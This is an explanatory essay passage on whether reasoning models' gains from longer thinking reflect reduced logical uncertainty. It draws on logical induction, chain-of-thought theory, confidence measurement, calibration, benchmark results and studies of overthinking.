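# Test-time compute in language models as evidence that beliefs improve with deliberation

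## Beliefs that change through thinking alone, and how they are measured in language models

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts that a reasoner already has. Someone who knows how to compute pi, but has never worked out its 87,653rd decimal digit, may be unsure whether that digit is even, and can find out by calculating. Only a new observation can remove empirical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about whether a coin tossed in another room came up heads. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) draw the distinction with these two examples in *Logical Induction*, and add that practical questions usually involve both kinds of uncertainty. A forecaster who wonders whether a bill will pass may not know how some members will vote, and may also not have worked out what the known votes imply.

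The distinction bears on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought, or intermediate text, before they answer. On many tasks they do better when they can think for longer, even though they receive no new information. Logical induction is a mathematical account of an idealised reasoner whose probabilities also improve with longer computation. How far the models' gains are evidence for the same kind of improvement depends on the content of the theory, the behaviour of the models, and what one counts as a belief in a language model.

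### Logical omniscience

Probability theory has a well-understood rule for learning from observation, Bayes' theorem, but no counterpart for learning by thought. The gap comes from a basic law of probability that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone certain of the axioms must be certain of the claim. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, its negation follows from the axioms, so the claim must have probability zero. A probability of 10%, which is sensible for someone who hasn't done the calculation, breaks the law either way.

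Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Logical Induction* gives the example that probability theory leaves no room for doubt about whether a given number is prime. Bayes' theorem cannot correct this later, because no observation can change a probability of 0 or 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the difficulty at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 proposed a weaker standard of coherence that a limited reasoner could meet. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967. One way to weaken the standard is to apply the law only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. The reasoner may then doubt theorems it hasn't proved, but it has no guidance on which probability to assign before it finds a proof, and most of the interesting cases arise then. If nobody has an efficient way to guess distant digits of pi, it is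 natural to assign about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7", because about a tenth of such claims are true. Garrabrant and colleagues credit this answer to L. J. Savage, also in 1967. Logical induction is an attempt to find a general principle behind such answers. The principle is that no betting strategy that runs in polynomial time, meaning reasonably fast, should be able to make unlimited profits against the reasoner's probabilities while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that meets this standard a logical inductor.

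### Reasoning models and test-time compute

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes a model that assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens given all the previous ones, and a decoding procedure that picks one. Everything the model has written becomes part of the input to its next step. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) recounts how chain of thought began as a prompting technique, with users getting better answers to multi-step problems by asking for intermediate steps, before developers built the practice into training.

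Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, ask why this should help at all, given that reasoning brings in no new data from the world. Their answer turns on how training text is organised. Encyclopedia pages on cities usually describe the climate and pages on countries name the capital, but a page on France seldom gives the climate of Paris. A model that must state the climate of France's capital directly has to relate two things it has rarely seen together. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, each remaining step is familiar. With A for the country, B for the capital and C for the climate, the model replaces a badly learned P(C | A) with

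P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A), summed over the values of B,

which is valid when A says nothing further about C once B is known. For a simplified learner that sees only neighbouring pairs from a chain of variables, Prystawski and colleagues prove that the roundabout estimate has less bias than the direct one. The learner had the separate facts already and lacked their joint consequence, so its uncertainty was logical. A fact that never appeared in training, and that nothing in training implies, is for the model like the coin in the other room.

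Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, rather than the computation used to train it. An early paper, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), examined whether a model can use extra computation to answer hard queries more accurately, and how that compares with building a model about 14 times the size. A thinking budget controls how much computation the model may use, either through a ceiling on tokens or through a coarser setting, such as the low, medium and high levels of reasoning that Mei, Zhang and colleagues compare in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025).

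A model can use extra computation serially, in one longer chain, or in parallel, in many separately sampled answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measure both in units of the token limit for a single answer, which is 131,072 tokens in mathematics and programming. Their smaller parallel protocol uses up to two units to produce two answers and keeps one by a fixed rule. The larger uses up to four units, three for separate answers and one for having the same model read all three and pick one. Their serial protocol also has a four-unit limit, but the model critiques its first answer and revises it if it finds fault. A model may stop well short of these limits, so a higher limit does not guarantee more thinking.

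Each independent sample is generated without access to the others, so drawing more of them gives a more precise estimate of how the model already tends to answer but doesn't change that tendency. Taking a majority vote can look like improvement through thought when the model is usually right, but it lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a vote over three samples raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8%, or lowers it from 40% to 35.2%. A longer chain can change the tendency itself, because the model can use a result it derives early in every later step. This makes the serial form the closer counterpart of a reasoner who revises beliefs over time.

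Tasks also differ in how well they separate thinking from observation. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics problems, the model gets no feedback until it has answered, but in their office-style workflows it receives responses from simulated apps, which are observations. A model that does better on the workflows with a larger budget may have thought more or gathered more information, so gains in mathematics are cleaner evidence that thinking alone helps.

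### Four readouts of belief

An answer can be checked with just an answer key, but checking a belief also requires a probability, and it is not obvious that a language model has one. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) reviews the case that models have real degrees of belief and finds it inconclusive. Such degrees of belief could explain some abilities, such as spatial reasoning, but are not clearly the best explanation. Most experimenters set the question aside and use "belief" loosely for whatever number they extract from the model. There are four common procedures for extracting this number.

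The simplest is to draw many answers and count. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, run a model K times on one question, take the most common answer, and use its share:

share = (number of samples that give the most common answer) / K.

With ten samples, the measured share can change only in steps of 0.1, and each sample requires a full chain of thought. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues cut a chain after k tokens, let the model finish it many times from that point, and record how often each final answer comes up. Repeating this at several cuts shows how the shares change. In their illustration, 12 is the most common answer at first, but 18 later replaces it. Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, wanted such a trace to find out which parts of a chain influence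 the answer and which merely sound plausible. All these counts measure how consistent the model's answers are, so a wrong answer that the model gives every time gets a share of 100%.

Some measures of belief use the model's token probabilities. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a widely used one called P(True), in which the experimenter shows the model a question with its own full response, asks whether the proposed answer is true or false, and records the probability of the token for "True". Another measure is the probability of the generated text itself, which *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) contrasts with counting how often sampled answers agree. The main obstacle is access, since most deployed models don't expose these probabilities, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes. Reasoning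 models add another difficulty, because the probability of the final answer is conditional on the chain of reasoning before it. Once the chain has ended in "so the answer is 18", the token 18 will usually be near certain, however much doubt the earlier text contained.

Experimenters can also ask a model to state its confidence. In their basic prompt, Mei and colleagues ask for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. Stated confidence is popular because it is easy to collect and works on any model, but it can depend heavily on the wording of the request. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) put the same questions to five small models in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a wrong answer lost two points. The rank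 correlation between formats never exceeded 0.25. Models passed on about a quarter of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

For the last readout, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, have a second model read the reasoning and assign a belief score between 0 and 1, once for the beginning of the output and once for the end. They use a judge because neither token probabilities nor self-reported scores reliably reflect a model's degree of belief, and because a judge sees roughly what a human reader would see. The method suits open-ended questions, such as whether a conference will accept a paper, where sampled answers are hard to match up. Its weakness is that the judge scores the text, so a model that writes in a confident tone will look confident. Any bias in the judge also enters the measurement, although He and colleagues report consistent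 results across several judges.

Different readouts of a model's beliefs can disagree. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, stated confidence had almost no correlation with agreement among samples or with the output of a classifier applied to the model's internal states. Those models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and were not reasoning models. By contrast, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that for the best models, one stated probability recovers over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from many responses. But Del and colleagues found that averaging stated confidence with the share of samples that agree separates right from wrong answers better than either alone, so the two carry partly different information in reasoning models too. A capable model's stated probability is probably a fair summary of how it will behave. Showing that beliefs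 changed during thinking still requires using the same readout before and after, because switching readouts could itself produce an apparent change.

### Accuracy, calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a model gives n answers. For answer i, let pᵢ be its confidence by one of the readouts, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy ignores confidence altogether:

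accuracy = (1/n) Σ yᵢ.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of truth: of the answers that get 80%, 80% should be right. To measure departures from it, Mei and colleagues and many others sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, B₁ to B_M, and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in a bin, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are right and conf(Bₘ) their mean confidence. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome:

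Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better for both. If an answer has a chance q of being right, the expected Brier score for confidence p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest at p = q, so a model minimises its expected score by honestly reporting the chance that its answer is right.

Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions after brief thinking, with 65% confidence on each, and gets 60 right. It answers them again after long thinking, with 95% confidence on each, and gets 80 right.

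| | Brief thinking | Long thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Stated confidence | 65% | 95% |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.2425 | 0.1825 |

After brief thinking the score is 0.6 × 0.35² + 0.4 × 0.65² = 0.2425, and after long thinking it is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825. The Brier score has improved even though the calibration error has tripled, from 0.05 to 0.15. When every answer has the same confidence c and a share a of them is right, the score equals (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, and it rose from 0.0025 to 0.0225. The second depends only on accuracy, and it fell by more, from 0.24 to 0.16. If the model had given 100% confidence on all 100 questions after long thinking, it would have scored 0.20, still better than after brief thinking. A better Brier score after longer thinking may therefore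 show only that the answers improved, even if the model's calibration got worse.

Good calibration by itself proves little either. Someone who gives 10% to "this digit is a 7" for every distant digit of pi is almost perfectly calibrated without computing anything. Their Brier score is 0.09. Calculating the digits lowers the score to 0 but barely changes calibration. Ghosh and colleagues found something similar when they compared readouts on 842 questions, of which their models got about 28% right. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error, largely because it stayed close to that average, while agreement among samples had the better Brier score because it better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

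### Three views of the models' gains

On the most favourable view, reasoning models improve with longer thinking because they reduce logical uncertainty in the way logical induction describes. Critics of long chains of thought argue that this doesn't hold in general, because further thinking too often adds nothing or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A separate objection is that logical induction describes an idealised reasoner with guarantees over unlimited time, which is too different from a trained network working through one question under a token limit for either to be evidence about the other.

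No published work appears to compare logical induction with test-time compute. The comparison here draws on two separate literatures, proofs about idealised reasoners and experiments on trained models.

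## The view that reasoning models' beliefs improve as they think longer

A reasoning model that thinks for longer may be working out more of what its knowledge implies, as a person does with pencil and paper. If so, its answers should improve most where its uncertainty is logical, meaning that it has the relevant knowledge but hasn't worked out what follows from it. Most of the evidence for this view is about accuracy, and the first piece is a limit on what a language model can compute before it writes anything.

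### Why written steps add computation

Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so the number of layers limits how many operations can build on each other's results before the model produces its next token. A longer question increases the parallel work without adding layers. After producing a token, the model adds it to the input and runs all the layers again, so the next step can use what has already been written.

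In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) study how much writing out intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can compute. Simulating a finite-state machine, which reads symbols one at a time and remembers only its current state, is one kind of task that calls for serial work. An example is following a ball under five cups through a long list of swaps. Earlier work had shown that, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, a transformer that answers straight after reading cannot simulate every such machine at every input length, even with ideal weights. Under similar conjectures, it also cannot always tell whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of written steps grow with the length of the input, n, and ask which problems some transformer could then solve.

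| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | A small class of highly parallel problems, which probably excludes some finite-state machines |
| About log n | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory; no concrete problem is known where these steps help |
| About n | Every finite-state machine |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists on the one-way map |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

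The proof has a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step the machine takes. To continue, the transformer has to look back and find what it last wrote at a given place, and most of the technical work goes into showing that its attention mechanism can do this lookup. If CoT(t) stands for the problems that some transformer solves with t written steps, and TIME(t) for those that a Turing machine solves in t steps, the result is

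TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

where the upper bound ignores logarithmic factors. Written steps are thus a computational resource in the same sense as running time.

These theorems show what a network could do with suitable weights, but not whether training finds those weights. The constructions also assume idealised attention and a slight change to how the network normalises its numbers. But the main point also holds under other assumptions. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result by Li and colleagues for networks that store numbers with fixed precision. With a chain of thought, such a network of constant depth can solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

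If the list of swaps is long enough, a model that must immediately name which of five cups holds the ball can't finish the calculation, even though the question contains all the information it needs. The sensible probability for each cup is then 20%. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, it can become nearly certain of one cup without observing anything new.

### Chaining familiar inferences

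Besides limited depth, another reason to write steps down is that a model may have learned each link in an inference but not the connection between its two ends, as in the example of the climate of France's capital. Prystawski and colleagues prove a theorem about such cases, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. In this illustration, A, B and C are yes-or-no variables, B matches A with probability 0.9, and C matches B with probability 0.9. C then matches A with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The learner sees A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The theorem assumes a training objective that pulls every estimate part of the way towards an even split, so in this illustration the learner puts each neighbouring match at 0.86. Asked directly whether C matches A, it answers 0.5 because it has never seen the two together, and is off by 0.32. If it goes through B, it gets 0.86² +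 0.14² ≈ 0.76, which is off by only 0.06 despite including the errors of both links.

Prystawski and colleagues then tested the idea on small transformers trained from scratch. They built ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables and 100 random dependencies between them, and drew a million training samples from each. Each sample showed only a neighbourhood of related variables. In every world they also picked 25 strongly related pairs whose two members never appeared together in training. At test time they asked for the probability of one member given the other. The model answered directly, after filling in intermediate variables that the experimenters had chosen as ideal, or after filling in variables of its own choice.

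The model did better with either kind of intermediate step than when it answered directly, and its own steps worked about as well as the ideal ones. Filling in the same number of irrelevant variables did not help, so the gain came from the content of the steps and not from the extra tokens alone.

The gain also disappeared where the explanation predicts it should. When the samples showed nearly every variable at once, chaining was not substantially better than answering directly. When the neighbourhoods grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the model had no reliable links to chain, and its estimates fell back towards the target variable's base rate. For strongly related pairs that did appear together in the local training data, direct answers were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004. These results fit the favourable view, but they provide less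 evidence that longer reasoning helps. Some of the model's self-chosen chains were long, but within each training condition their length had no strong relation to accuracy. Including relevant steps improved the answers, though using more than a few did not clearly improve them further.

### Longer chains, votes and search

Developers get longer chains mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the chains that ended in a right answer more likely, so nobody has to write out the intermediate steps. OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely used model of this kind, in September 2024 and reported that its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, also from 2024, concluded that extra computation when answering can be more effective than a larger model.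 Other work that year found that the share of problems a model solves at least once keeps rising over hundreds or thousands of attempts. Those models are now several generations old, but the methods are still in use.

The simplest way to use parallel samples is to take a majority vote. If each sample is right 60% of the time and all wrong samples give the same answer, a vote of three is right 64.8% of the time, as mentioned earlier. All three samples are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. A vote of 101 samples is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each sample is right only 40% of the time.

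Voting can pick the right answer even when most samples are wrong, because wrong answers often differ from one another. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and six wrong ones come up 10% each, a vote over many samples will nearly always be right. As the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Prystawski and colleagues liken voting to the way they average over several sampled chains. In their setting, the intermediate steps reduce bias, a systematic error, while averaging reduces the random variation that sampling those steps introduces.

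A verifier, meaning a program or a second model that judges answers, can rescue a right answer that is rare. This method, called best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one that the verifier rates highest. If each attempt has a chance q of being right, at least one of n independent attempts is right with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 5% and 50 attempts, the chance that at least one attempt is right is about 92%, although a vote might well pick a more common wrong answer. The formula gives the accuracy of the whole procedure only if the verifier always recognises a right answer. A weak verifier can pick a convincing wrong answer, and more attempts produce more wrong answers it could pick.

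More attempts do not help when q is zero, and q seems to be close to zero for many hard problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The pattern of successes ruled out the possibility that GPT-5 would solve many more of them with another 100 tries. Even pooled runs from many models and setups seemed likely to level off below 70% for that generation of models. Results were similar, on a small scale, for the harder part of the benchmark, where GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems in each of two runs and 8 across both, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The second run added two problems to the total, though the model had not thought longer about any of them.

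Search combines the serial and parallel forms of test-time compute. In tree search, a system builds many partial solutions, scores them and extends only the promising ones, so later work depends on earlier results. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related method, the refinement loop, was the defining theme of the 2025 contest in abstract visual puzzles. In a refinement loop, the system improves a candidate program for each puzzle over repeated rounds. Both the model and the software running the loop contribute to any gain, so the gain is weaker evidence about the model's own thinking than a gain from one longer chain of thought.

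### Accuracy against budget

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurements. Its benchmark has 820 new problems that draw on widely available knowledge but require the solver to combine several kinds of reasoning. The researchers tested 11 models at two or more thinking levels each, for a total of 35 combinations of model and level. The results are fairly clean evidence about thinking because every problem was a single prompt with a single reply, and all the problems had been private until then, so no model could have seen them in training.

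Instead of plain percentages, Patel and colleagues report results from a statistical model that gives each problem a difficulty and each combination of language model and thinking level an ability, measured in log-odds, or logits. If the log-odds of the score on a problem rise one for one with ability, a gain of one logit raises a score of 50% to about 73%. The ability scale lets them compare runs with some answers missing, and its correlation with plain averages is about 0.99 across configurations.

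Turning on thinking raised scores substantially. Gemma 4 31B scored −0.85 with thinking off and +0.17 on its medium setting, and most of the configurations at the bottom of the table had thinking off. More thinking raised scores further. From low to high, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92 logits, GPT-5.4 Mini 0.74, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 0.62 each, on a table whose best and worst entries are roughly 3 logits apart. Gains of that size are comparable to the gap between two different frontier models. The improvement stopped at the highest settings, where GPT-5.4 Pro gained 0.012 logits from high to extra-high, well within the margin of error.

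Patel and colleagues' scoring favours large budgets because it counts attempts that came back cut off or empty for technical reasons as missing, not wrong. These failures occurred at high settings. GPT-5.4 failed this way on 2.3% of attempts at its extra-high setting, which was enough to pull its unadjusted average below its average at the high setting. The adjusted score puts extra-high ahead. Excluding the failures is right for measuring what the thinking achieved, but someone relying on the answers would still have lost those 2.3%.

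Other measurements show the same flattening. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as models get more time to reason. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, OpenAI reported a top score of 53.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by its figures the model scored only 1.7 points lower with medium reasoning. OpenAI was reporting on its own model, and the tasks involve more than reasoning.

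ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a less regular curve. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. On ARC Prize's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at maximum, but with reasoning off it scored 35.2%, twice its result at low effort. The whole test cost about $38,000 at low effort and $26,000 at maximum, probably because a model that has understood a game needs fewer moves to finish it. The games also respond to every move, so a better score may reflect better exploration as well as better inference.

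How the model kept its earlier reasoning mattered more than the effort setting. The standard setup carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. ARC Prize also tested a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and scores there ranged from 96.7% with no reasoning effort to 99.9% at high effort. This fits the account of written steps above, since an intermediate result helps only while the model can still access it. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference, so the result doesn't show that effort is unimportant.

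### Open problems at fixed and larger spending

Open conjectures are among the purest cases of logical uncertainty, because the axioms already settle each one (unless it is independent of them) and no experiment is needed to find the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős*, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős and still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. It got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

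A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further, less systematic attempts with Astra, often spending more per attempt and changing the setup. Across all their attempts, Astra resolved 5.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
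| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that the larger total is not a benchmark score, because budgets and numbers of attempts varied between problems. It is also a poor measure of longer thinking, because much of the money paid for attempts that started over from scratch.

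The cost of each success helps to separate the two. Each of the ten solutions to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and the model solved both problems in every attempt. Repeating the $300 attempt would mostly have solved these two problems again, though not always with the same argument, since the authors' first reading found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74. Each solution to the other three problems cost more than $300. These problems seem to have needed both longer attempts and some luck, since at least half of the attempts on each failed. The model made 172 complete attempts on the other 63 conjectures, between two and five on most of them, and none succeeded.

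A pricing error let some attempts run past the benchmark's $300 limit. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when the benchmark ran, so the software calculated its costs at another model's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which removed one success, a disproof of problem 1 at $405. In this single run, with one attempt per problem, nearly doubling the limit would therefore have raised the total from two to three. One extra problem is slight evidence, and the model also paced itself by a meter that showed the wrong amount, but the gain came from continuing an attempt rather than starting a new one.

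The disproof of Erdős's problem 1 is a striking example of what the favourable view describes. No two different selections of powers of two have the same sum. In 1931 Erdős asked whether any set of n whole numbers with this property must have a largest member at least some fixed multiple of 2ⁿ, and he conjectured that it must. Astra disproved this by constructing sets whose largest member eventually falls below any such multiple as n grows. The answer already followed from the axioms, so Astra could find it by computation, without any new observations.

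However, besides thinking, the model could run code, consult a computer algebra system, delegate tasks to copies of itself and search an offline archive of 476,000 mathematics papers. Running a calculation counts as computation because it derives a consequence of what is already given, but an unfamiliar paper is new information. The archive probably wasn't decisive, since neither it nor the more elaborate agent made any difference to accuracy in an earlier benchmark of open conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Those extra solutions show how quickly the field is moving, but they can't be added to the curve of accuracy against spending because they don't share a common budget.

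### Which tasks gain from thinking

If thinking longer improves a model's beliefs, the gains should be large in mathematics and logic and small on questions that depend on what the model already knows, since thinking cannot supply a missing fact. This is the view's most useful prediction because other explanations of the gains don't obviously imply it. For instance, if extra tokens made models more careful in general, the gains should be spread more evenly across both kinds of question.

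The prediction fit the results from 2024 models well. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched the papers of three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points in symbol manipulation, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logical reasoning. In all other categories together, accuracy was 56.1% with direct answers and 56.8% with chain of thought. Even that small difference may overstate the benefit, since writing a chain uses more computation than answering directly, and a fair comparison would probably give both methods the same amount.

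Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Chain of thought raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on grade-school arithmetic problems but made almost no difference on questions of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. On MMLU, an exam covering many school and professional subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

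They then separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from execution, such as solving them. Most of the benefit came from execution. Transformer theory predicts this, because a long calculation requires serial work that a fixed stack of layers cannot do in one pass. The results were better still when the model wrote the plan and an ordinary solver program carried it out.

Some apparent exceptions support the pattern. For example, a set of navigation questions that gained a lot relies on counting steps. MuSiQue is harder to reconcile with the pattern. Chain of thought brought no overall improvement on it, even though its questions require combining several facts, like the question about the climate of France's capital. Perhaps the models could already make such short connections without writing them down. If so, a question can involve logical uncertainty for a reader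 but little or none for the model, and the type of task is only a rough guide to how much thinking can help.

In GIM, a newer test of models trained to reason, gains were again largest on problems that depend on reasoning and smallest on those that depend on knowledge or retrieval. Moving from low to medium thinking raised quantitative reasoning by 0.37 logits and logical reasoning by 0.31. Moving from medium to high raised them by a further 0.22 and 0.26, but raised world knowledge by only about 0.12.

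Two of GIM's categories fit the view less well. "Spatial and intuitive" problems gained the most in the first step, 0.42, ahead of mathematics and logic, but only about as much as world knowledge in the second. Mental rotation and packing problems arguably involve calculation too, so the early gain need not count against the view, but it's not obvious why the improvement should stop so soon. Problems about satisfying constraints should have been among those that gained the most, yet they gained the least in the first step, 0.17. Patel and colleagues partly explain this by how the problems were sorted. An AI model assigned each problem to one category, and it usually put hard problems that mixed constraints with mathematics or logic under mathematics or logic. The problems left under "constraints" were mostly easy ones about following instructions. In the second step, the constraints category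 gained 0.21, nearly as much as mathematics.

The gain in world knowledge also needs explaining, since the simplest version of the prediction implies no gain. One of GIM's problems suggests how thinking can help. A historian presents a letter dated October 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead has a ZIP code, but the United States did not introduce ZIP codes until 1963, so the meeting probably never took place. A model may know when ZIP codes were introduced and still answer the question as asked, because it has not connected that fact to the letter. A problem that seems to test knowledge can therefore depend on inference. GIM's problems mix these demands deliberately, so its categories separate logical from empirical uncertainty only roughly. A better test would first establish which facts a model knows, then compare how much thinking helps on questions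 that need only those facts and on questions that need a fact the model lacks.

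## The view that longer thinking often fails to help or does harm

Researchers use "overthinking" both for extra thinking that adds nothing and for thinking that replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Only the loss of right answers counts against the view that deliberation improves beliefs. A reasoner with no logical uncertainty left has nothing to gain from more computation, so wasted tokens on easy questions are expected under that view. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the loss of accuracy as a consistent finding too. It reports that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then declines.

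### Thinking without a gain

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) compares Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Thinking made little difference on simple tasks for models with more than about 4 billion parameters. It also hardly helped on questions of any difficulty that mainly require recall, as one would expect if thinking cannot supply a missing fact.

Cognitive biases are a harder case for the favourable view. Anchoring, for example, is the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. Someone who sees that the number is irrelevant can discount it without learning anything new, so longer thinking ought to weaken the bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the biasing detail, and the model chose an option on a scale with n points. The bias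 score was

s = k · (mean choice with the detail − mean choice without it) / (n − 1),

where k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. On an 11-point scale, a shift of one option gives a score of 0.1 or −0.1.

Kraishan compared reasoning models from four developers with counterparts that answered without thinking. The reasoning models were no less biased, with scores averaging 0.031 further from zero, a difference within the margin of error. No model's bias fell reliably as it thought more. Anchoring averaged +0.163 and was as strong at the highest amounts of thinking as at none. The framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes appear as losses instead of gains, was reversed, at −0.336.

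However, the models' actual thinking varied much less than the ceilings that Kraishan requested:

| Mean thinking tokens | Ceiling 0 | Ceiling 1,024 | Ceiling 4,096 | Ceiling 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Raising the ceiling on thinking eightfold lengthened Claude's thinking by 42% and GPT-5.1's by 2%. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept thinking even when the ceiling was zero. A few hundred tokens of thinking did not remove these biases, and the experiment was a fair test of that, but it hardly tested long deliberation. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, and five scenarios are too few to rule out chance.

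### Accuracy that rises and then falls

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced models to think for longer. Whenever a model was about to end its thinking, they replaced the end marker with the word "Wait". They tested three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics problems from grade-school to competition level. On the grade-school problems, the smallest model got 82.2% right with its normal thinking, which averaged 385 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. All three models improved and then got worse on all three sets of problems.

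Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the initial gain is an illusion. In their explanation, each "Wait" spreads the model's answers more widely without improving its reasoning. They picture the answers as a bell curve with variance σ², and the reward for an answer as another bell curve with variance σᵣ², centred a distance d away. The expected reward is then

1/√(2π(σᵣ² + σ²)) · exp(−d² / (2(σᵣ² + σ²))).

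If the model's answers are far from the target, a wider spread helps at first because more of them land near it by chance. The benefit peaks when σᵣ² + σ² equals d². Beyond that point, widening the spread moves more answers away from the target than toward it. If the model's answers are close to the target, with d smaller than σᵣ, any extra spread hurts.

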